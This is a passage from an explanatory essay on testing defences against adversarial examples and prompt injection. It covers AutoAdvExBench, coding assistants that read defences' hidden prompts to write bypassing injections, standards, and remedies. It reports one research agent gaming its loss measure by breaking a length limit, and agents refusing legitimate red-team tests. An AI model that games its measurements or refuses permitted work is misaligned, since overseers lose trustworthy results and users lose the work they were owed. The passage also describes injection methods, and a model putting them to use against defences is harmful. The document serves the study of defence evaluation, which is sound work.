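The shortage is worse for language models. Rando and colleagues observe that attacks on these models increasingly depend on human improvisation, which leaves developers without an automatic way to search for strong attacks.

### Combining known techniques by program

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. In 2021, Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the process without a language model (*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*). They noticed that people build adaptive attacks from the same few kinds of parts: a search algorithm with its settings, a loss function, and a change to the network that makes it easier to attack, such as removing a layer or applying BPDA. Their tool, A3, searches for a combination that works against a given defence.

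A3 first uses a standard attack to try the possible changes to the network, and keeps what helps most. It then tests many combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on a small sample of images. The best quarter are tested again on a sample twice as large, and A3 repeats this step until one attack is left or the sample includes every image. It then looks for a second attack that does best on the images the first one failed on, and so on.

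The researchers compared A3 with AutoAttack on 24 defences. A3 found between 3.0% and 50.8% additional adversarial examples on ten of them. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack's and typically ran twice as fast.

A3 can only combine parts that someone has put in its library, so Yao and colleagues left inventing new techniques to people. This is not a severe limit, since Tramèr and colleagues had broken all thirteen of the defences they studied with existing techniques. A bigger practical limit is that somebody has to get the defence's code running in a form that A3 can take apart. A language model that reads and writes code might be able to do that.

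### How AutoAdvExBench works

Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test whether agents can carry out a whole attack. They wanted published defences with the researchers' unmodified code, and started from almost every paper uploaded to a large preprint server over ten years.

| Step | What was left |
|---|---|
| Collect the papers | 612,495 papers |
| Pick out adversarial machine learning with a simple text classifier | Just over 10,000 papers |
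| Pick out possible defences with GPT-4o | 1,652 papers |
| Select distinct defences with public code, by hand | 211 papers |
| Get the code to run | 46 papers, with 51 implementations |

There are more implementations than papers because some papers propose several defences and some defences have code from more than one team. Most of the 211 still didn't run after a few hours' work, usually because they needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The researchers also kept only one or a few versions of adversarial training, since an attack on one version would probably work on the rest.

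For comparison, they added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course on testing robustness. The exercises are also defences from the literature, but the course rewrites them to be as simple and easy to analyse as possible.

The agent gets the defence's code, a working way to run it, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to return an altered version of each image within the budget, which is 8/255 under $L_\infty$ for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. It has no limit on time or attempts. It may also get the paper that describes the defence, but in early experiments the paper didn't help and sometimes made the results worse.

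A program can check the result by running the defence on the returned images and counting the correct answers, so nobody has to judge whether an output was harmful, as they do in many tests of language models. An attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images. A defence that starts at 90% has to fall below 45%.

This rule is objective, but it doesn't measure whether a published claim was true. A defence with 90% clean accuracy that claimed 80% under attack but really had 50% would count as unbroken. AutoAttack also wouldn't count as having broken the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under that attack. If the benchmark contains networks like that one, a perfect score may be impossible.

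### Where the agents got stuck

Existing general-purpose coding agents couldn't break any of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent for this task, which works through four steps in order:

1. Wrap the defence in a function that takes an image and returns probabilities.
2. Make that function differentiable, so that it has gradients to follow.
3. Run FGSM, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
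4. Extend it to a many-step attack such as PGD.

The table shows how many of the 51 real defences each model got through at each step. Success in the middle steps is partly a matter of judgement. The last row gives the average accuracy under attack, compared with 85.8% on unaltered images.

| Step | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working function | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
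| Differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Average robust accuracy | 72.7% | 76.6% | 78.5% | 67.2% | 63.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of these, failed on 40 defences, half of them at the first step. Many defences alter the image with complicated Python code that the agent couldn't convert into operations a neural network library can handle. With some randomised defences, it had a correct solution but didn't recognise it because the outputs never matched exactly.

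Old software was another obstacle. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and the agents spent most of their time calling functions that don't exist in that version.

The later failures were closer to the problems human testers have. In one case the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with its own, which returned the sum of the input pixels. The gradient of that sum isn't zero, but it is useless for finding adversarial examples. When a defence obfuscated its gradients and PGD stalled, the agent never found the right fix, although Athalye and colleagues had published remedies seven years earlier.

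### From 21% to 37%

Carlini and colleagues released their first *AutoAdvExBench* results in a preprint in March 2025. They added stronger attackers in the version that appeared that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference (Carlini, Debenedetti et al., 2025).

| Version | Attacker | Real defences broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
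| July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| July 2025 | Strongest ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

(A caption in the preprint gives 17% instead of 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real defences.)

Every attacker did much better on the exercises than on the real defences. Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to the state of the code, since the flaw in a real defence may sit among a thousand unrelated lines. The step-by-step results support this, because many attempts ended before any attack had started. Part of the difficulty in 2025 was therefore ordinary software engineering rather than a lack of ideas about how to attack.

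Scores on the exercises were also a poor guide to which model would do best on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences.

Some of the defences already had published attacks, which might have been in a model's training data. In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues doubted that this contamination mattered much, because the scores were low and giving the agent the published attack paper didn't significantly improve them. Both arguments get weaker as models improve, because a better model could use an attack from its training data. A successful attack would still be valid despite contamination, but the score would be a poor predictor of how the agent would do against a new defence. The researchers suggest updating the benchmark with newer defences.

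They also warn against treating a success in the benchmark as a definitive break of the defence, because they may have used poor settings or simplified versions to get 51 implementations running. The altered images prove that this copy of the defence makes errors, but its developers could fairly reply that it isn't the version they proposed. The developers couldn't say that if they had run an agent on their own final code.

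None of these figures measures what agents can do now. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the public record of the agents' attempts, covers no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no score for a model released in 2026 seems to have been published. The rise from 21% to 30% within a few months is a reason to expect a higher score today, but it compares only two models, which is too few to estimate how much higher.

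### Coding assistants against prompt-injection defences

Defences for language models are often easier for an agent to work with, since much of the defence may be written in plain English. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, describes using coding assistants such as Claude Code to attack the defences Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants read each defence's code, found its hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote injections to get around them. They raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

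That range is for the largest increases, so it doesn't show what a typical attack would gain. The method is still informative because the assistants, unlike AutoDojo's attacker, had the defence's code and could read the hidden checks that Data Sentinel and MELON depend on.

### Should an automated attack be the minimum test?

*Claudini* (2026) reports that agents with a library of more than 30 existing attacks on language models wrote new attack programs that outperformed every attack in the library. The paper proposes making this kind of automated attack research the minimum test for defences, and argues that a defence that fails it can't credibly be called robust.

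There is a good case for using AI agents as attackers. They have no stake in the defence, and a successful attack is usually easy to confirm, whether a person or an agent found it. In the March 2025 tests, the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so there is little excuse for publishing a defence that such a cheap test would have broken.

But the developer, who has a stake in the result, still chooses the agent, writes its instructions and decides when to stop. "Automated attack" is also too loose a standard, because it covers very different amounts of effort. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), which proposes a detector, reports a test with AutoDojo, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite the injections over six rounds. That is an automated adaptive attack, but it involves much less effort than having an agent run a hundred experiments to design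 a new attack method.

In *Claudini*, the agents did far worse without the library of earlier attacks, even with internet access. Most of their progress came from recombining known methods and adjusting settings, and the researchers regard this progress as a lower bound on what research agents can do. The researchers also had to watch for cheating. After one agent ran out of real improvements, it lowered its measured loss through tricks such as breaking the test's limit on the length of the attack text. None of these tricks helped on new targets.

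The proposal is therefore reasonable as a minimum if it specifies the model, the library of attacks, the amount of computation and the information the agent gets about the defence. It would also need regular updating, because the best agents of March 2025 failed to break most of the real defences in AutoAdvExBench.

### What a failed automated attack shows

An agent can fail to break a defence because it never mounted a working attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never produced a usable gradient for 29 of the 51 real defences, so its failure to break them is not evidence that they are robust. An agent may also refuse to attack. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) quotes Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda of the security firm Dreadnode, who has seen agents decline legitimate tests because the underlying model treated the goal as harmful. A tester who looks only at the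 final success rate could mistake either problem for a strong defence, so somebody has to read the agent's logs.

An attack that runs may still be poorly suited to its target. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, reports that AutoDojo hardly improved on the original attacks when tried on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paper leaves this setting out of its adaptive tests because it put little extra pressure on the defence, and notes that the finding applies only to that attack and that model. Leaving it out was right, because reporting the low success rate would have made the defence look better than the test could justify.

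Attacking agents also succeed more often when they can retry, and several together find more attacks than one alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* describes a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another, sees the reply and tries again. The defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. The attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time after 15 rounds. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best of them found alone.

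When an agent fails to break a defence, how much that should reassure the developer depends on how often the agent finds flaws that exist. If 90% of new defences have a serious flaw and an agent finds 37% of such flaws, its failure against a new defence lowers the probability that the defence is flawed only from 90% to 85%. If the agent found 95% of flaws, the probability would fall to 31%. Developers can estimate this detection rate by running the agent on defences with known flaws, which is a standard check on any attack. For an agent, the test should use flaws that nobody has described publicly, because an agent may find a flaw much more easily if it has read about it.

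## What can a passed test justify?

A test result can support a decision to deploy only after someone turns it into a claim about the system. People often report the same result as claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No attack we tried succeeded | A record of the attacks, their settings and their results | Every other attack |
| No attack of this kind succeeded within this effort | The same record, a definition of the kind and the effort, and evidence that the attacks can find flaws that exist | Other kinds of attack, and attackers who try harder |
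| No attack exists | A certificate | Inputs, changes and machines that the proof doesn't cover |

A developer who tried a single weak attack can truthfully say "No attack we tried succeeded", so the statement is little evidence of robustness without a list of the attacks. Many defences that were later broken had only this kind of evidence when their developers called them robust.

Testing can usually support, at most, a claim about one kind of attack and a stated effort. "White-box attacks within an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, with up to 12,000 passes through the network per image" is specific enough for somebody else to repeat, but "white-box" alone is not. One reviewer of the 2020 paper in which Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences complained that even they hadn't specified whether each attacker could obtain the training data, the gradients, the scores or only the labels.

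Only a proof can show that no attack exists, and the proof may cover fewer attacks than the deployer has in mind. In a 2018 talk, Athalye and colleagues compared two definitions of an adversarial example. They said the correct definition is an input crafted to fool a neural network, but that this is hard to formalise. The other definition, a misclassified input within a distance $\epsilon$ of a given one, is easy to formalise but incomplete. Such a proof, or certificate, rules out only adversarial examples that fit the second definition.

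A careful claim might read (the figures are invented): "Version 3.1 of the classifier, on its production hardware, was 60% accurate on 1,000 randomly chosen images under AutoAttack at 8/255. Two outside testers with full access each spent three weeks on attacks designed for this classifier, and neither lowered the accuracy by more than one percentage point. Nobody tested stickers, rotations or repeated attempts." The last sentence is probably the most useful to a deployer and the easiest to leave out.

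### What the margin of error covers

A robust accuracy of 60% on 1,000 images has a sampling error, because another 1,000 images would have given a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.030,$$

or about 3 points either way. The developer can therefore say that *this attack* would leave between 57% and 63% of similar images correctly classified. With 10,000 images the margin shrinks to about 1 point.

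None of this accounts for the possibility that a stronger attack would lower the score. AutoAttack lowered the published score of feature scattering by 24 points, eight times the 3-point margin. Testing more images with the original attack would have narrowed that margin, but the score would still have been too high.

Since a better attack can only lower the measured accuracy, the developer can be 95% confident that worst-case accuracy is below about 62.5% (the one-sided upper limit). Worst-case accuracy could be below the lower limit, 57%, which is the figure a deployer would like to rely on.

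### How many attempts does the attacker get?

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^n$. Even an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 500 attempts with probability $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
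|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.3% |

Small tests can't rule out low success rates. An attack with a 1% success rate still fails 300 times in a row about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that 500 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing any success, a developer would need to run about 29,000 attempts and see every one fail.

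Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. A 1% average success rate could also mean that the attack always works on one image in a hundred and never on the others. Retrying the same image would then be useless, but an attacker who can choose the image would soon succeed. The tester should therefore report results for each input as well as the average.

Attackers make attempts in large numbers. Several US states used a face-recognition service, ID.me, to check people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, it detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool it with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, according to Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At that volume, a success rate of one in a thousand would let through about 80 false identities.

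Other branches of security hold defences to a far stricter standard than machine learning does. Carlini (2019) compared them in a talk, crediting the comparison to David Evans. In cryptography, the expected success rate of an attack is $2^{-128}$, and a scheme counts as broken if an attack reaches $2^{-127}$. For computer systems security, the figures are $2^{-32}$ and $2^{-20}$ (about one in a million). For machine learning, they are $2^{-1}$ and $2^{0}$, so a defence is respectable if half of the attacks succeed and broken if all of them do. The comparison is partly a joke, but a deployer who hears that a defence "held up" should know which standard the speaker is using.

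### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, as it stood in April 2026, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. For cybersecurity, providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples.

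The article doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a pass mark. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission is to encourage. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but this requirement doesn't mention accuracy under attack. A provider could apparently meet it by publishing a clean accuracy of 94% without any robustness figure.

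These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The delay leaves time to settle what "appropriate" means in practice. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and in the parallel ones for general-purpose models, and want the legal terms brought closer to those of machine-learning research. For example, they explain that researchers use "robustness" for failures with and without an attacker. In Article 15, the paragraph on robustness deals with errors and faults, and attackers appear in the next paragraph, so a developer and a regulator could agree that a system is "robust" and mean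 different things.

There is good reason to leave the test out of the law. If the Act had prescribed the best attack of 2017, providers would now be passing a test that researchers know is weak. But if the law leaves the test out, standards have to supply the details, and existing standards give few.

### What NIST and ISO/IEC specify

The NIST taxonomy is voluntary. It classifies attacks and describes the known defences and their limits, but it isn't a test procedure. It doesn't recommend how much risk is acceptable, and it deliberately leaves aside how an organisation should decide whether to deploy a system in light of the attacks. Vassilev and colleagues do advise people who propose a defence to try to break it, and to measure robustness together with accuracy and other properties, since a gain in one can hide a loss in another.

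The ISO/IEC 24029 series, from the two main international standards bodies, covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report that gives background on existing methods (ISO/IEC (2021)), and Part 2 is a full standard on selecting and applying formal methods to prove robustness (ISO/IEC (2023)). Part 3 covers statistical testing, and ISO/IEC still listed it as a draft in June 2026, with voting closed.

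The draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sensibly requires developers to specify the conditions the system will meet and to justify the pass mark in writing. They must fix the pass mark before the assessment, so that nobody can choose it after seeing the score. They must also test combinations of disturbances, such as poor light and noise together, as well as each one separately.

The two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness proposes measuring the error rate under a fixed maximum change, and lists FGSM and PGD among the methods a tester can use. It doesn't specify a number of steps or restarts, or mention adapting the attack to the defence. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 4.4% under FGSM and 10.7% under their most thorough PGD test. If the developer set the maximum error rate at 5%, the network would pass under FGSM and fail under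 PGD.

More worryingly, the draft also suggests that low entropy, meaning that the network is confident in its predictions, indicates greater robustness. But defensive distillation made networks extremely confident with little gain in robustness. A developer who relied on this measure could give a good score to the kind of defence that researchers have spent years breaking.

For several of its measures, the draft also tells the developer to consider the system robust "along that property" if the result is within the threshold. That qualification is correct, but it is likely to be missing when the result appears in a sales brochure.

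### Why misleading results survive

Developers mostly test their own defences, and NIST's advice to attack them first is hard to follow. Vassilev and colleagues admit that the work is difficult and slow, and that evaluations are less rigorous as a result. Developers can also make a particular mistake even when they know about it. Carlini writes on his website that every defence in one group got its results by making the attacker's optimiser fail, although the developers had argued at length that this was not the case.

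Researchers are rewarded more for proposing new defences than for checking old ones. Reviewers generally welcomed the study of thirteen broken defences, and one, a security researcher, thought it important because it exposed the low quality of the defence papers that get accepted. Another listed as a weakness that Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques, so the technical part wasn't novel. For a deployer, though, a defence that falls to a known attack is more worrying than one that falls to a brilliant new one, since far more people could have broken it. The same reviewer suggested covering only a few interesting defences, which would have made the paper more readable but hidden how consistently the defences failed.

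As a result, a few people do much of the checking. Carlini reports that he has broken more than 30 published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones.

The original claim also stays in circulation after a successful attack. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues in correspondence, but that doesn't change the abstracts later readers find. Later papers may also keep listing a score that a stronger attack has superseded, as Habibi and colleagues did with the diffusion purifier DiffPure.

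A mistaken claim of robustness is even harder to correct when the code is missing, because the developer can dismiss an attack on a rebuilt copy by saying it isn't the original. AutoAdvExBench found that even public code often doesn't run.

Together, these problems bias published rankings. Suppose ten defences would all keep 45% accuracy under the best attack, but each developer's own test overstates that accuracy by 0 to 20 points. The top-ranked defence will score near 65% because its test used the weakest attack. A deployer who picks the defence with the highest published score is therefore partly selecting for bad testing.

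Something similar has happened in privacy research. A model inversion attack tries to reconstruct recognisable faces from a network that learned to identify people. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, re-tested nine privacy defences that developers had often evaluated with one fixed attack. They changed the attack's loss function and raised its learning rate tenfold. With one defence, a separate classifier then matched 69.2% of the reconstructions to the right person, up from 10.5%. On the same set of faces, leakage rose by factors of 1.16 to 6.59 across all the networks tested, and the largest increases were among the defences with the strongest reported privacy.

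The result also depended on which classifier graded the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained network, the standard classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained classifier recognised 90.1% of the same pictures. Smith and colleagues also found that the more robust networks tended to leak more. A developer who makes a face-recognition network more robust may therefore make its training data easier to recover, which is a practical reason to follow NIST's advice and measure several properties at once.

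### Which remedies help?

Independent attackers address the incentive problem most directly if they have full access, enough time and permission to publish what they find. If they cannot publish, a company could hire five teams and quote only the one that found nothing. The contract should therefore require the company to report every result.

Releasing the trained network and its code lets anyone check the claim, including people the developer would not have thought to hire. There is little reason to withhold research defences, but releasing a malware detector that is in use would also give real attackers white-box access. A reasonable compromise is to give the full system to selected testers and publish their methods and results, though outsiders then have to trust the choice of testers.

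Bounties attract people with unusual ideas, and the developer pays only for attacks that work. But an unclaimed prize is hard to interpret. If an attack would take three weeks of skilled work and the prize is $500, nobody competent may have tried. The organiser should at least report how many people took part, what access they had and roughly how long they spent. Hiding a known flaw in the system would also help, since participants who miss it could easily have missed a real one.

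Retesting matters because the deployed network often differs from the one that was tested. Developers commonly store weights at lower precision so that a network will run on a phone. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the resulting errors can reduce robustness, and cite work showing that someone can prepare a language model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful when a user compresses it by a standard method. The ISO/IEC draft requires assessments of a change in arithmetic or software to cover each operation and any reordering of the calculations. It also requires the developer to collect fresh data regularly during operation and apply the original thresholds.

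Retesting on fresh data with the old thresholds won't reveal a better attack. A network can become less secure without changing, because somebody publishes a new attack method. It would be sensible to rerun the tests after every change to the system and every important advance in attacks, and to put an expiry date on any claim of robustness.

The remaining option is to limit the damage when the model is wrong. Article 15 allows providers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing the application on the assumption that prompt injection will sometimes work, for example by using several models with different permissions, so that the model that reads untrusted web pages can't send email.

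A safeguard can be as simple as locking an account after five failures. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, this cuts the attacker's overall chance from 99.3% to 4.9% without any change to the network. The attacker can open more accounts, so the limit has to apply to people or devices as far as possible. It also won't stop someone who prepares the attack on a copy of the model and needs only one try.

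Human review has a similar gap. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, most made with simple tricks such as cropping or blurring. Review gives analysts a chance to catch these attacks, but they never see a page that the detector confidently misclassifies.

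I would rely on these safeguards most where a single error could do serious harm, because they still help if the robustness claim is wrong. But they can also block legitimate actions, as when permissions that stop an agent from paying a fraudster also stop it from paying a bill.

### Is an imperfect test better than none?

Testing before deployment is usually worthwhile, even though there are theoretical reasons to expect that it will never be complete. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a language model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that can trigger it. They still argue for testing because it can close off many routes and make an attack more difficult than most would-be attackers are able or willing to carry out. For most systems, an attack that takes a month of expert work is a much smaller problem than one that takes an afternoon and a downloaded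 program.

A failed test is useful even if the attack was crude, because it gives the developer a concrete input that the system gets wrong. The developer can then delay the release, repair the flaw or restrict how people use the system.

A weak test can do harm if passing it leads developers to take more risks. Suppose that 100 systems each have a serious flaw, and a test finds 40 of the flaws, which the developers repair. If they deploy the other 60 systems with the same safeguards they would have used anyway, the test has helped. If they treat the pass as a reason to remove human review or give an agent access to a bank account, those 60 systems may do more harm than all 100 would have under the original safeguards. Developers can avoid most of this risk by deciding on the safeguards before seeing the result, and by relaxing them only on evidence about the kinds of attack those safeguards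 were meant to stop.
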